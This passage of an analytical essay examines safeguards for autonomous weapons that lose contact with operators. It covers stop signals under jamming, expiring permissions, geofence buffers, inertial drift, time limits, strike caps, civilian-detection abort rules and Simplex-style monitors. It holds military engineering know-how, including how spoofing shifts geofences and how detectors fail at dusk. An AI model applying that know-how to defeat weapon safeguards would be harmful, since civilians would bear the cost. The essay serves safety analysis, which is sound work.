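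**Self-destruction** prevents capture and, if it works, leaves no live munition behind. US test ranges use a similar method. Under *FTS Commonality*, a standard from the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, a vehicle with a fail-safe termination system ends its own flight if it loses the command signal for too long. Anyone proposing to use that system must provide evidence of how often it would end a flight by mistake and prove that the public would be protected. Range staff can clear the area below before a flight, but a commander sending a weapon over a city can't, so destroying it there may cause the harm that a halt is supposed to prevent.

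The Pentagon's guide also says that a weapon should alert its operator before self-destructing and let the operator override the decision. Neither is possible without a link, so a weapon that destroys itself on losing contact would need an exception to this advice. Its designer should at least be able to explain why a reversible response would be worse.

The best choice also depends on where the weapon operates.

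| Setting | Waiting | Returning | Going inert or self-destructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Some drones can hover and others can circle, but both use up energy | Fast, but needs fuel and a position fix | Wreckage or explosives fall on whatever is below |
| Land | The vehicle can stop at once and use little power | Slow, with people and obstacles in the way | Easy to do, but anyone may walk up to the vehicle |
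| Sea surface | A boat can stop its engine but will drift, perhaps into a shipping lane | Often feasible over long distances, with other vessels to avoid | The boat may float on as a hazard |
| Undersea | The weapon may be able to rest on the seabed | Needs navigation without satellite signals | The weapon may lie unseen for years, and nobody can easily check that it is safe |

In one of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle lost its command signal and retreated along a preset route at reduced speed, using obstacle sensors at the rear. In another, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable went into its preset safe state, which meant spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch would have been a better design, though it would work only while the boat could receive a signal.

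For underwater weapons, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as lost contact. A minute without a signal may indicate a problem for an aircraft, but operators may plan for a submerged weapon to go days without one. The guide calls for systems that can distinguish planned from unexpected loss. A submerged weapon can do so only if it has a contact schedule, with a missed contact triggering the lost-link response.

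### Keeping some human contact

Designers can often avoid a complete loss of contact. A jam-proof fibre-optic cable is the simplest option, but the drone has to carry the spool, which limits its payload and range (dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026). That range is growing. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres are on sale in Russia, though this doesn't prove that drones can use the full length in combat. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026) reports that front-line use of another fibre-controlled attack drone was growing in November.

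A cable also makes loss easier to detect. A radio link that drops for 3 seconds will probably recover, but a broken fibre won't. A fibre-controlled weapon can therefore use a very short timer with few false halts, provided its designers ensure that ordinary equipment faults don't register as a break.

Relays offer more range without a cable. In a mesh network, each drone can pass on messages for the others, so a message may have several routes to its destination. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russia's use of mesh networks in the long-range drones that strike Kyiv, and *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (Militarnyi, 2026) gives the resulting control range. These reports weaken the argument that distance alone forces a designer to give up live control.

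Each extra hop is another place for the link to fail. If each of five hops works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 77 percent of the time. Adding a second, separate chain would raise the chance that at least one works to about 95 percent. That figure assumes the chains fail independently, which they would not if one jammer covered both.

Scheduled check-ins suit weapons that can't stay in contact. A submerged weapon could raise an antenna every half hour, and a drone could climb above a ridge. With half-hourly check-ins, an order to stop would wait 15 minutes on average and up to 30. That is soon enough to pass on news such as a ceasefire, but too late to stop an attack when a bus has just pulled up at the target. Each transmission may also reveal the weapon's position. A weapon that only listens avoids that risk, but its operators can't tell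 whether it received the order.

### Why a stop signal can survive when video fails

The remaining option is to give up images from the weapon and keep only the ability to send it a stop command. A receiver can read a bit (a single 0 or 1) if it arrives with enough energy to stand out from noise and jamming. The energy per bit is the received power divided by the number of bits per second, so sending a message more slowly puts more energy into each bit.

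Suppose the video needs 5 million bits a second and the stop signal needs 50. At the same power, each bit of the stop signal carries 100,000 times as much energy. Engineers express such ratios in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm, which here gives:

10 × log₁₀(5,000,000 ÷ 50) = 50 decibels

If both signals use the same transmitter power, antennas and error correction, and are spread over the same band of frequencies, the stop signal can therefore tolerate 100,000 times as much jamming power as the video. If the stop signal occupied only a narrow part of that band, a jammer could concentrate all its power there, and the advantage would shrink or vanish.

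The margin matters because a jammer near the target is usually much closer to the weapon than the operator is. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance. If a jammer is 200 metres from a drone and an equally powerful operator's transmitter is 20 kilometres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger, or 40 decibels. A video link that can tolerate jamming only up to the strength of its own signal will fail, but the stop signal will still get through with 10 decibels to spare.

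Ten decibels is a small margin, since the test-range standard calls for 12 decibels of spare signal strength in nearly all directions even with no enemy interfering. *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM* (2020), on communications for urban aircraft, warns that obstacles can weaken a signal by several tens of decibels, enough to cut a link, and predicts that aircraft will need several links for that reason. One building between the operator and the drone could use up the whole 10 decibels.

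Ordinary command channels have only part of this advantage. *Communications Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) reports that standards for mobile networks allow at least 25 million bits a second for the high-definition video a pilot flies by and 300,000 for the commands sent back. The lower rate gives the commands a margin of only about 19 decibels over the video. A dedicated stop channel at 50 bits a second would add another 38 decibels, so a reviewer should ask whether the weapon has one or receives its stop order over the normal command link.

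However, the channel is slow and carries little information. At 50 bits a second, a 100-bit message takes 2 seconds to send, and a weapon flying at 50 metres a second covers 100 metres in that time. Much of the message has to be a code that authenticates the sender. The channel also does only one of the four jobs of a live override, getting the order to the weapon, so it is most useful when the operator learns of the reason to stop from a source other than the video.

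### Expiring permission

A weapon that depends on a stop signal will keep attacking if the signal doesn't arrive. With expiring permission, the weapon halts unless the operator renews its authority to attack within, say, ten minutes.

The closest working model is the fail-safe system on test ranges. A timer starts when the command signal disappears, and the system ends the flight if the timer runs out. The timer's length depends on the vehicle's performance, and on newer receivers a single valid command resets it. Two receivers can be linked so that neither ends the flight until both detect a failure, which protects against one faulty receiver but not against jamming that blocks the signal to both. TRMC's standard covers vehicles on ranges under the control of safety officers, so it shows that the mechanism is practical but not that it would work well in combat.

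A permission can stay in force even when some renewals are blocked. If an operator sends a renewal every minute and jamming blocks half of them at random, a five-minute permission lapses only when five in a row fail, which would happen about twice in a two-hour mission. A ten-minute permission would lapse only after ten failures in a row, which would happen in about one mission in 18.

The longer permission also lengthens the period when nobody can stop the weapon. At the earlier rate of one event every ten hours that should cancel an attack, the chance of such an event is about 0.8 percent in five minutes and 1.7 percent in ten. If jamming blocked everything from the start of a two-hour search, a weapon relying on a stop command would face an 18 percent chance of such an event. In this example, doubling the permission to ten minutes removes most of the false halts and keeps the risk at about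 a tenth of what it would be with a stop command alone.

These benefits depend on a person deciding to renew. A heartbeat shows only that the radios work. If software at the operator's station sends the renewals automatically, they also show only that the radios work, and the weapon may go on attacking with nobody paying attention. The Pentagon's guide allows the "control entity" that commands a weapon to be either a person or software, so a reviewer can't assume that a renewal came from a person. Even a person may start renewing out of habit. Fewer renewals, each with a summary of what has changed since the last one, might get more thought than one every minute.

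Each renewal also needs an authentication code and a time stamp, or an enemy could record an old renewal and replay it to keep the weapon attacking. The weapon's clock has to be reliable for the same reason.

Once its permission lapses, the weapon must still act in some way, such as waiting, returning or switching to a defensive hold. The main objection to requiring renewed permission is that an enemy can stop the attack by blocking the renewals. A commander may accept that risk for a search near a town but refuse it for the defence of a ship under missile attack.

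A weapon with an expiring permission still needs a stop command, because an operator who can reach the weapon shouldn't have to wait ten minutes for it to halt. The test-range standard requires that the fail-safe never interfere with a commanded termination, and the same rule makes sense for weapons. The permission and stop messages are short enough to share one low-rate channel.

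## Limits on place, time and number of strikes

An expiring permission works only while somebody can renew it, but three simpler limits need no contact after release: a boundary on a map, a deadline and a maximum number of strikes. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations called for limits on duration, area and scale of use, and the US directive's time-and-area clause is similar. A commander can understand such limits without knowing how the targeting software works. If jamming blocks satellite signals, the clock and strike counter keep working, but the weapon's estimate of its position becomes less accurate, which makes the map boundary less reliable.

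### How a geofence works on board

*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, divides geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify an approaching violation and act to avoid it. The stored boundary is a list of corner points that form a closed shape, often with a floor and a ceiling. The software compares each new position estimate with that shape. In one common test, it draws a line outwards from the position and counts how many sides of the shape the line crosses. If the number is odd, the aircraft is inside.

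*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), on monitoring autonomous aircraft, describes another test that draws a line between the last two positions and checks whether it crosses the fence. This can catch an aircraft that clips a corner between two updates. The same monitor raises an alarm when position data are stale or arrive late, because even a correct calculation can give a wrong answer if the data are old.

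NASA's Safeguard, a separate unit that attaches to a drone and carries its own position sensors, is a well-documented example. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes its three nested boundaries. The outermost is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. The "terminate" boundary is inside it, set back by the farthest distance the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary is further in, and when the drone reaches it, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn back. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats it as out of control and triggers a last resort, such as cutting the power or opening a parachute. Both inner boundaries move further in as the drone speeds up.

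Most commercial geofences share their sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot, so the fence fails if the autopilot does. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out this weakness, which is the reason for a separate unit, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. They cite a Fire Scout, an uncrewed military helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. In a weapon, the same argument favours keeping the fence separate from the software that picks targets.

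In one series of NASA flight tests, an eight-rotor drone crossed a boundary repeatedly while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres a second towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. It turned back three times, getting closer on the later attempts because it was flying more slowly. The team then made the autopilot ignore the warnings, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone. The tests used small, slow drones over NASA's own campus, with no enemy interference. Safeguard's backup for satellite navigation in these tests was a network of ground transmitters, which an army would find it very hard to install around a target.

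Designers can also choose a gentler action at the fence. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) simulates drones that slow in proportion to their distance from the boundary, reaching zero speed when they get there. That method suits a machine that can hover, but a fixed-wing weapon would stall and fall. The civil drone in *DesCert* has 5 seconds to move back inside its safety margin. If it can't, it lands and ends the mission.

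### How wide the buffer has to be

The buffer is the gap between the line where the weapon acts and the line it must not cross. The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, from Britain's civil aviation regulator, requires drone operators to allow for navigation error, imprecise flying, map error and delays in the system. The German government's planning tool, which dipul's *Volume planner instructions* explain, also asks for wind speed, glide ratio and the time a parachute takes to open. Most of this fits into one sum:

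buffer = position error + (speed × reaction time) + distance needed to stop, turn or fall

A fixed-wing weapon can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn away from the fence or come down. In a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle φ, it travels a further *v*²/(*g* tan φ) towards the fence, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it cuts its power at height *h*, it travels about *v*√(2*h*/*g*) before it hits the ground, ignoring air resistance. The figures in the table are based on 20 metres of position and map error, a reaction time of 1 second and a permitted area 2 kilometres square.

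| Speed and action | Reaction distance | Turning or falling distance | Buffer | Share of the square left to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres a second, turn at 30° of bank | 50 m | 440 m | 510 m | 24% |
| 50 metres a second, cut power at 100 m | 50 m | 230 m | 300 m | 49% |
| 25 metres a second, turn at 30° of bank | 25 m | 110 m | 155 m | 71% |

Halving the speed cuts the turning distance to a quarter, so a slower weapon can use far more of the same box. Cutting the power needs less room than turning at the higher speed, but it drops an explosive on whatever lies below. The falling distance is also less certain than the formula suggests, because it depends on wind and on propellers that keep spinning after the power goes. NASA (2020) had to account for both when it studied drones that Safeguard had deliberately shut down near a boundary.

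Real buffers can be larger still. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a German survey campaign that flew more than 10,000 kilometres in July 2023. At 25 metres a second, the drone needed about 320 metres between the edge of its flight area and any populated place, roughly double the figure in the table. This included room for a failed drone to come down. In slower, lower modes, the clearance fell to about 160 and 80 metres.

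The same campaign shows that a fence depends on an accurate map. Baader and colleagues found official data so incomplete that they had to use satellite images to find buildings, even though they were working in Saxony in peacetime. An exclusion zone around a hospital does not protect a clinic that moved into a school last week.

Unlike a survey drone, a weapon can stay inside its geofence and still strike outside it, because its sensors may pick out a target beyond the boundary. The software therefore has to check the target's estimated position as well as the weapon's, with a buffer for errors in measuring the distance to the target and for the reach of the blast. A reviewer should ask whether the geofence applies to the weapon's position, the target's, or both.

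### When satellite navigation fails too

An enemy who jams the operator's link may well jam satellite navigation too. The weapon can then use inertial navigation, which measures changes in speed with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. The computer adds up acceleration to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. Inertial navigation uses no radio signals, so jamming doesn't affect it, but small sensor errors accumulate.

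Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, and nothing corrects it. After time *t*, the velocity error is *bt* and the distance error is ½*bt*². The middle column below shows the errors from a bias of one thousandth of *g*, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared. The last column shows the separate effect of a gyroscope that drifts by 10 degrees an hour. The computer's estimate of which way is down slowly tilts, so it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration, and the error grows with the cube of time.

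| Time without correction | Error from the accelerometer | Error from the gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 5 minutes | 440 m | 2,100 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,770 m | 17,000 m |

Drift is smaller with better sensors and can be larger with cheap ones. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) concludes that inertial navigation helps for seconds or minutes, depending on its quality. After ten minutes, the accelerometer error alone would exceed the distance from the centre of the 2-kilometre box to its edge.

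A fixed buffer is eventually too small if the position error keeps growing. The usual remedy is for the weapon to estimate its position uncertainty and halt when that exceeds the part of the buffer reserved for position error. If the designer reserves 200 metres, the accelerometer error exceeds it after √(2 × 200 ÷ 0.0098) seconds, or about 3 minutes 20 seconds. An accelerometer ten times better would extend this only to about 10 minutes 40 seconds, because the time grows with the square root of the improvement. Under jamming, the geofence therefore works in effect as a short time limit. The weapon must also be able to halt wherever it is, for example by suspending its authority to attack, because it can't reliably fly back to the middle of an area it can no longer locate.

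The rule depends on how well the weapon estimates its uncertainty. Aviation receivers calculate a protection level, a distance that the true error should almost never exceed, and raise an alarm when that level passes a set limit. *Assessment of GNSS Performance and Error Bounding for SAIL III UAS Operations* (González-deSantos, Bruzual and colleagues, 2025) compared receivers against positions known to within centimetres. During one episode of radio interference, a receiver costing about €1,000 and following an aviation standard raised alarms for 369 seconds, while its protection level rose to about a kilometre. The protection level on a receiver costing about €200 stayed below 8 metres, and the true error exceeded that level for 46 seconds.

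That excess was less than half a metre, and only in height, so it would hardly matter beside a 300-metre buffer. On a day when the upper atmosphere was disturbed, the cheaper receiver's horizontal error also exceeded its bound, for 638 seconds and by up to 1.4 metres. The bound failed in fairly mild conditions, without any enemy action, so a reviewer would have little reason to trust it in combat.

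The stricter receiver has the opposite weakness. Near a tall building it raised alarms for about 5 percent of a day, and in degraded conditions its error bound could be nearly a kilometre larger than the actual error. A weapon using it would halt many times when its position was good enough. A fence still needs a bound on the worst plausible error. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) warns that a navigation system can have a small average error and still not give a trustworthy position.

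Matching the ground against a stored map can stop the drift. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a test in which a drone's position estimate was deliberately started 32 metres from the truth. After the drone observed some trees, its software cut the error to about 4 metres. The method worked better in towns, which have more distinctive features. Open water has almost no features to match, and shelling can change a town before anyone updates the map.

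Spoofing is harder to handle than jamming because the weapon may calculate a small uncertainty around a false position. Comparing positions within a swarm doesn't necessarily reveal the error. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that if false signals shift every drone's calculated position by the same amount, the distances between those positions stay correct, so checking them reveals nothing wrong. The remedy is to give at least some of the drones a position reference that doesn't depend on the satellites. Without one, the fence shifts along with the false position, which is one way drones can stray across borders.

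### Lessons from automated flight termination

Rockets are the best-established example of a machine that ends its own flight under rules that people set beforehand. Traditionally, a safety officer watched the rocket's path and sent a destruct command if it strayed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* quotes the head of the US Air Force's Space Command as saying that a Falcon 9 launch on 19 February 2017 was the first to use a fully automated system. According to an Air Force engineer in Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, staff still write the safety rules but now load them into the rocket before launch, so much of the work happens earlier. A commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance likewise does much of the work before launch.

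Launch engineers have also had to deal with losing track of a rocket's position. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* (2006), a US rule for rockets under human control, requires a "data loss flight time" for each stage of the early flight. This is the shortest time in which a rocket that had been flying normally could endanger a protected area, and it is the basis for deciding how long a flight may continue without tracking data.

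The launch rule gives a weapon a stricter limit than the drift calculation does. A weapon flying at 50 metres a second, 3 kilometres from a town, could reach the town in 60 seconds. If it needs 440 metres to turn away, it must start turning within about 51 seconds of losing its position. The drift calculation allowed 3 minutes 20 seconds because it assumed that the inertial sensors still worked to specification, whereas the launch rule assumes that the weapon may already be heading the wrong way. Over open sea a designer might accept the longer time, but near a town the launch rule seems the better model.

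The rule also recognises a point in a normal flight after which no debris can reach a populated area. A designer can similarly limit a weapon's fuel or battery so that it couldn't reach the nearest town even if every other limit failed. Jamming can't extend the weapon's range, though a strong tailwind might.

Another launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an independent source to validate data from a rocket's guidance system before anyone uses the data to decide whether to terminate the flight. The principle also applies to weapons, but the safety record of launches applies much less, because a rocket's safety system is meant to keep the rocket away from people, while a weapon's has to govern a machine sent to an area to destroy something there.

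### Time limits

A deadline is much easier to enforce than a boundary. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about a seventh of a second in two hours, and radio jamming doesn't affect it. But satellite signals carry the time as well as position, so a weapon that sets its clock by them could accept a false time and stay active too long. The safer design counts seconds from release and ignores any correction that would extend the mission.

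Even if the weapon keeps time accurately, the commander's information about the area goes out of date. Suppose a commander has checked that an area is empty of civilians, and that civilians then arrive at random, once every two hours on average. With this rate, the formula from the earlier two-hour search example gives the chance of at least one arrival within *t* hours as 1 − e^(−*t*/2). That is 15 percent after 20 minutes, 39 percent after an hour and 63 percent after two hours. Solving for *t* gives the time limit for a chosen level of risk. To keep the chance of an arrival below 5 percent, the weapon has to stop within about 6 minutes of the check.

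A time limit should run from the last reliable observation. If the reconnaissance picture is 30 minutes old at launch and the flight takes another 20, a 20-minute search ends 70 minutes after the last observation. The chance of an arrival by then is 44 percent, compared with 15 percent during the 20-minute search alone. A planner who wants a longer search can send a scout just before launch.

The model omits a good deal, including departures. If each group stays for 15 minutes on average, the chance that somebody is present at a given moment is about 9 percent after 20 minutes and never goes much above 12 percent, however long the search lasts. On a road with passing traffic, a shorter deadline may therefore reduce the danger from each strike only slightly. In a village where families are returning home to stay, the original figures are closer to the truth.

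The formula also assumes that arrivals are spread evenly over the day. Six arrivals in twelve hours average one every two hours, but if all six come during a two-hour morning market, the chance of an arrival within 20 minutes is 63 percent during the market and zero for the rest of the day. Arrivals also depend on the fighting. Shelling may empty a street or send refugees down it, and a weapon's first strike may bring rescuers and relatives into the area the weapon is still searching. The formula doesn't account for how many people arrive or whether they come close enough to be hurt. It is useful for comparing deadlines, but a commander needs observations of the place to choose one.

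The time limit must also specify whether the weapon has to start its attack or hit its target before the deadline. A weapon with a 40-second final approach could start an attack one second before the deadline and hit 39 seconds after it. If the hit must come before the deadline, the weapon must start its last attack at least 40 seconds earlier.

### Caps on the number of strikes

A single-use drone can strike only once. A cap on the number of strikes matters for a weapon that can fire repeatedly, such as a drone with several bombs or an uncrewed gun, and for a group of weapons released under one order.

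A cap on the number of strikes limits how many times a weapon can hit the wrong thing before a person reviews what it has done. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 5 percent with a cap of one, 14 percent with three and 40 percent with ten. But software errors are often not independent, because a program that mistakes one tractor for a rocket launcher will probably make the same mistake with the next. In an area with ten such tractors, a weapon with no cap might attack all ten, while a cap of two would stop it after the second.

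A low cap also reduces the problem Richard Moyes raises of one legal judgement covering many strikes. With a cap of ten, the commander has to be able to justify ten strikes in advance, including the last, which will happen after the other nine have changed the scene.

The weapon has to regain contact or return before a person can authorise more strikes. It should then report what it attacked and, if possible, send pictures, so that the person knows how the last strikes went before approving more. If it neither regains contact nor returns, the cap on strikes is final. The cap has a military disadvantage, since an enemy could use up a cap of three with three convincing decoys.

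The strike counter should count every attempt, including misses, because a bomb that misses its target can still cause damage elsewhere. It should keep its total when power is lost, because otherwise a restart would restore the full allowance. Weapons that can't communicate can't share a counter, so the commander has to divide the allowance among them before launch. For example, if twenty drones are allowed five strikes in total, the commander can authorize five of them to make one strike each and limit the other fifteen to searching.

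### How the limits combine

A weapon with all three limits stops attacking when it reaches any one of them. If jamming starts as a 20-minute search begins, the weapon with 200 metres reserved for position error halts after 3 minutes 20 seconds, long before its time limit. If it is also limited to one strike and makes it in the first minute, it halts then.

Each limit also prevents some of the damage when another fails. If spoofing defeats the fence, a weapon flying at 50 metres a second can still travel 60 kilometres before a 20-minute deadline, so the deadline does little to confine it. A one-strike cap would still restrict it to a single strike, wherever it was. With a cap but no deadline, the weapon could wait for days before striking.

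The risk from people arriving during a search depends on both the area of the box and the length of the search. If people come to all parts of a 4-square-kilometre box at the same rate, cutting it to 1 square kilometre reduces arrivals from one every two hours to one every eight, and the chance of an arrival in 20 minutes falls from 15 percent to 4. The weapon could search the smaller box for 80 minutes with the same 15 percent chance. In practice people follow roads, so a commander may reduce the risk more by redrawing the box to exclude the only road than by removing three quarters of the fields.

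However tightly a commander sets these limits, they contain no information about what is inside the permitted area. A drone can't use them to distinguish a rocket launcher from a tractor or to detect that soldiers have surrendered. If a bus pulls up beside the lorry five minutes into a 20-minute search, the drone is still within its limits on place, time and number of strikes, so these limits don't prevent it from attacking.

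These limits work best where the commander can vouch in advance for everything the weapon might find. A stretch of sea far from shipping lanes that patrols have just checked may meet that condition for half an hour. A town would probably stop meeting it within minutes, unless the weapon could detect something like an arriving bus.

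## Aborting on what the weapon's own sensors report

A weapon out of contact can react to an arriving bus only if its designers gave it both an abort condition that covers buses and sensors good enough to detect them. The software on the drone attacking the lorry might check several such conditions many times a second. It might check whether the object it is tracking still looks like the lorry the pilot chose, whether people, civilian vehicles or a protective sign such as a red cross have appeared nearby, whether its confidence in the identification has dropped, and whether a camera has failed. It might also check whether the scene looks unlike the images its developers trained it on, because nobody can then be sure how it will behave.

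When a weapon's sensors are blocked, its response depends on how the designer wrote the abort rule. If smoke covers the lorry, a drone that must keep the lorry in view to continue will abort, possibly for no good reason. A drone that aborts only when it detects civilians will continue, because it detects none. For each abort condition, a reviewer should ask what the weapon does when the sensor reports nothing.

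### Finding people from the air in poor conditions

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested software that finds people in drone images for search and rescue. An abort condition for civilians also depends on finding people in images. They used three detectors of different designs and two sets of images: HERIDAL, with 337 people in 101 high-altitude pictures of wilderness, and SARD, with 1,097 people in 862 frames filmed from lower altitudes. They altered the images to simulate nine conditions, each at three levels of severity. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a team in the field would have to. The table gives the share of people the three detectors found at the most severe level.

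| Simulated condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (unaltered) | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Glare off water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The rain figures differ so much partly because the simulated streaks grew with the size of the image, while the people in both sets were about the same size in pixels. The figures are therefore weak evidence about rain at different altitudes. The low-light result is more robust. The harshest level left about 4.5 percent of the original light, which is dim dusk rather than darkness, and no detector found anybody. Even with a third of the light left, one detector found 45 percent of the people in the HERIDAL images, another found 5 percent and the third found none.

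The simulation might exaggerate the problem, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real night images from drones. It found 2 of the 759 people in them, and 4 after extra training on darkened images. The images showed city scenes and the detector had been trained on countryside, so darkness was probably not the only cause of the misses. But a weapon may well have to operate in darkness and unfamiliar surroundings at the same time.

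In daylight, a detector like this could be a useful trigger for aborting an attack. If three passengers get off the bus and the detector has an independent 88 percent chance of finding each, it misses all three about 0.2 percent of the time. At dusk the misses aren't independent, because the same lack of light hides everyone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call the failure silent, since a picture of people the software can't detect gives the same result as a picture of an empty field. They point out that an aircraft can easily measure the light around it. A weapon could do the same and abort the attack when it is too dark for its civilian check to work.

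Poor conditions can cause false halts too. In the harshest glare, one detector's false alarms on the SARD images rose from 33 to 655. Raising the detection threshold would remove some of these, but the detector would also miss more real people.

Detection software gives each object a score between 0 and 1, but this score isn't necessarily the probability that the software is right. On the HERIDAL dataset, the best threshold was 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another. A manufacturer's statement that a weapon aborts below 90 percent confidence is therefore of little use without the error rates at that threshold, measured in the conditions where the weapon will operate.

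### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

Some monitors check whether incoming data resemble the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that such a monitor has to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow ones, such as plants growing in a field where a robot works. It should also track the flow of data and the software's outputs and delays, because a frozen camera can keep supplying images that resemble the training data.

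*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested methods from three open-source toolkits by giving them images from a different dataset. Methods that checked each image separately mostly took a few milliseconds or less, but their accuracy was modest. Methods that compared whole batches could work well with enough data, which takes time to collect.

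If a batch method needs 100 images and the camera takes ten a second, a result takes 10 seconds, a quarter of the drone's 40-second final approach. Checking each image separately is faster but causes false halts. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per image and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in the approach's 400 images is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Requiring three alarms in a row would help, but less than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and an error in one will often recur in the next.

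An unfamiliar-scene monitor would be a good backup for a person detector at dusk, since darkened images look different from daylight ones. It probably wouldn't react to the bus, because buses beside lorries are common and the training images may contain thousands of them.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the complex software

Since nobody can fully verify a large learned system, engineers often put a simpler system in charge of it. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller runs the machine, a monitor watches it, and a basic safe controller takes over when the monitor flags the situation as becoming unsafe. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical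 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this limits the learned controller's authority to the times when the safety conditions hold. The design doesn't make the learned controller trustworthy, and engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

NASA's Safeguard, which can force a drone down at a boundary, works on similar lines. Its job is fairly easy to specify, because a position is either inside a fence or outside it. Perception is harder. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a monitor for self-driving cars that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A conventional geometric program looks for obstacles in the lidar data, and the car brakes if its learned software has missed one. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

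*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. An obstacle farther away has to be taller. Knowing how far ahead detection is certain, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

Suppose a drone's monitor followed the same rule, with invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.3 metres for *b*. It would be certain to detect a 3-metre bus from 135 metres away and a 1.7-metre person from 70 metres. The drone in the earlier example had to be at least 75 metres from the target to turn away. The monitor would therefore be certain to detect the bus in time, but not a person standing alone.

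The guarantee also depends on assumptions that suit a road better than a battlefield. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away. They also assume that a safe action always exists, such as braking in a car, but a drone 50 metres from the lorry has none left.

A more basic limit is that the monitor can detect an object but can't identify it. That is enough for a car, which shouldn't hit anything, but a weapon is meant to hit some things and not others, and no formula defines a civilian the way a height and a distance define an obstacle. The best substitute may be a cruder rule, such as aborting if any large object appears within 20 metres of the aim point after the pilot has locked on. The weapon would then abort for the bus without having to recognise it. It would also abort for a second military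 lorry, which a commander might accept near a town. The rule wouldn't help if the bus was already there at lock-on and the pilot didn't notice it, and a weapon that searches for its own targets has no approved scene to compare with.

*Synergistic Simplex* allows a crude monitor to be improved with information from the learned software only if that information comes from a function separate from the one being monitored. The car's obstacle monitor may use the learned lane detector to ignore obstacles in other lanes, because finding lanes doesn't depend on finding obstacles. It may not use anything the learned obstacle detector relies on, such as a shared step that cleans up the image, because a fault there could make both the detector and the monitor miss an obstacle, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

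### When one fault blinds both

Suppose a weapon's targeting software misidentifies 1 percent of the objects it decides to attack, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those errors when its failures are independent of the software's. The remaining 10 percent get through, for an error rate of 0.1 percent. Now suppose half of the errors have causes that also blind the monitor, such as dusk or mud on a shared lens. The monitor catches none of that half, which leaves 0.5 percent, and misses 10 percent of the other half, which adds 0.05 percent. The total is 0.55 percent, or 5.5 wrong attacks per thousand, compared with one per thousand if the failures were independent.

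In general, with a misidentification rate *p*, a share *s* of errors that blind both systems, and a monitor that catches a share *c* of the rest:

remaining error = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

| Share of errors that blind both | Monitor catches 90% of the rest | Monitor catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 0.505% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

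Improving the monitor from 90 to 99 percent cuts the remaining errors tenfold if the two systems' errors have no shared causes, but barely reduces them if half the causes are shared. In that case, the money would be better spent on making the two systems fail differently.

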